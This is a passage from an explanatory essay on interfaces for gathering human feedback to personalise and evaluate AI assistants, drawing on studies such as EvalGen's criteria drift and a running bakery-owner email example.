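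The software should look for example emails that two reasonable readings of the owner's comment would treat differently, such as the reminder about Ruth's bill, instead of picking emails at random. If the rule gives the wrong result for one email in ten, four random emails would include at least one mistake only 34% of the time ($1 - 0.9^4$), and the owner would have to read 22 to have a 90% chance of seeing one.

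Several recent systems include parts of this process. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options, such as two films, and the model shows the preferences it infers from their choice. They can confirm, adjust or remove each inference before submitting it. The model presets a level for each preference, which saves effort, but a tired user may leave a wrong level in place.

*Maru* (2026) infers rules from the way people rearrange an interface. People accepted 88 of these rules and rejected 6. This suggests the inferences were usually reasonable, although people may also accept a rule without thinking about its consequences. Ordinary actions such as sorting and deleting produced 76% of the rules that people created or changed, while editing the rule panel by hand produced only 3%. The bakery owner probably won't visit a settings page to look for mistakes either, so the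 confirmation should appear next to the draft she is already reading.

People may not know how to fix a rule that is wrong. Participants in *Editable XAI* (2026) edited rules for tasks such as predicting heart disease. They found repeated editing tedious, and one said, "I don't know exactly where to improve." People would find it easier to respond to a specific suggestion, such as "Leave out unpaid bills?", than to fill in an empty editing box.

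### Why one round isn't enough

Even a careful answer on the confirmation screen may not be final. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers create automatic checks for the output of a language model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each one. The developers gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen kept the checks that agreed best with those grades.

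In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants needed criteria before they could grade outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes. One participant, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, recommended making everyone look at 20 examples first.

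Some participants went back and changed their grades. Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output only to be consistent with earlier grades. Grading for consistency makes the data look tidier but teaches the software a standard the person no longer holds.

More grades couldn't fix every misunderstanding. Two participants wanted a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while the other wanted it to write "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a program that looked for the # character, which suited only the second participant. When Shankar and colleagues asked whether the checks matched their grades, participants' ratings ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7 and averaged 3.8.

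Like these developers, specialists in other fields also revise their criteria. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their grading criteria more descriptive while comparing a chatbot's answers with an AI judge's scores. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that people should derive scoring criteria from examples, and that these criteria must work together and cover every case.

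A bakery owner might approve using first names in emails to all long-standing customers in March. In June, she sees "Hi Margaret" in an email to the manager of a large hotel and realises that using a first name should depend on how well she knows someone rather than how long she has known them. If the software keeps both judgements, the training data will contradict itself. The software should show her the earlier answers that conflict with the new one and ask which she still agrees with.

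Changing standards also make it hard to tell whether the assistant has improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) deals with this problem by having people rate some of the same research ideas in both rounds of a study. The bakery could do the same with old drafts:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{new}_{\text{June}} - \text{old}_{\text{March}}) - (\text{repeat}_{\text{June}} - \text{repeat}_{\text{March}})$$

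Suppose the owner's average score was 3.6 for the assistant's drafts in March and 3.5 for its new drafts in June. She also rated the same ten old drafts in both months, and their average fell from 3.8 to 3.3, so her standards rose by 0.5 points. After adjusting for that change, the assistant's drafts improved by $-0.1 - (-0.5) = 0.4$ points.

### Two research fields with different formats

Researchers who study interfaces and those who train models often work with different kinds of feedback. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers, most of them from 2019 to early 2024. Machine learning and language researchers mainly used numbers and text, and often collected ratings and rankings for training. Human-computer interaction researchers seldom studied ratings or rankings but explored a wider range of other formats, including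 sketches and location data, that machine learning researchers had rarely used.

Shen and colleagues found that machine learning researchers typically use feedback as training data, while researchers in human-computer interaction analyse it to understand people. This may be one reason so few studies measure both how much effort feedback takes to give and how much it improves the model.

Shi's framework is meant to bring the two sides together by dividing an interface into five stages. The system selects outputs, turns them into a form people can take in, and displays them. People then explore what they see and give feedback. A designer can use the stages to find where an interface fails. For example, a clear display won't help the bakery owner if the system selects only emails to new customers.

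Shi compares six interfaces, including DxHF and the interactive tool for comparing groups of a program's behaviours. They help people judge in very different ways, but all six end with a choice or ranking that is turned into comparisons for training. None lets people give feedback in words, such as "Don't be so stiff." Shi suggests that future interfaces could also collect corrections, demonstrations and descriptions.

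### What recent user studies measured

User studies of interfaces often measure whether people liked a tool, felt in control or found it easy to use. These results matter because people will abandon a tool they dislike, but the results don't show whether the model improved.

Some recent studies also test what the feedback produced. In *Evalet* (2025), participants corrected the criteria a language model used to grade outputs. The researchers then used each person's criteria to regrade ten new outputs that the original criteria had graded wrongly. They regraded each output three times and counted how many of the 30 grades were right.

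*GUIDE* (2026) followed designers through several rounds of feedback on generated app interfaces. One test scored each round's designs using only earlier feedback, as the system would have to in practice. As feedback accumulated, learning from people's preferences worked better than averaging reference designs.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) studied how people experienced a personalised assistant. Participants compared its replies with those of an ordinary assistant, and a second study looked at satisfaction over several sessions. People often preferred replies whose timing or style suited the situation. The paper concludes that data from many users can show which qualities matter, such as formality, but not whether a particular person wants more or less of them.

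| Study | What it measured |
|---|---|
| *Evalet* | Whether the revised grader stopped making known mistakes, and people's confidence |
| *GUIDE* | The scoring model after each round, and people's views of the final designs |
| *DxHF* | The quality of people's comparisons |
| *Maru* | How people created rules, and whether they accepted inferred ones |
| *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* | Preferences between replies, and satisfaction |

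The bakery could collect both kinds of evidence with little effort. The owner could say how easy the confirmation screen was to use. A month later, the software could count how many drafts she still had to rewrite, with separate totals for old customers, new customers and unpaid bills.
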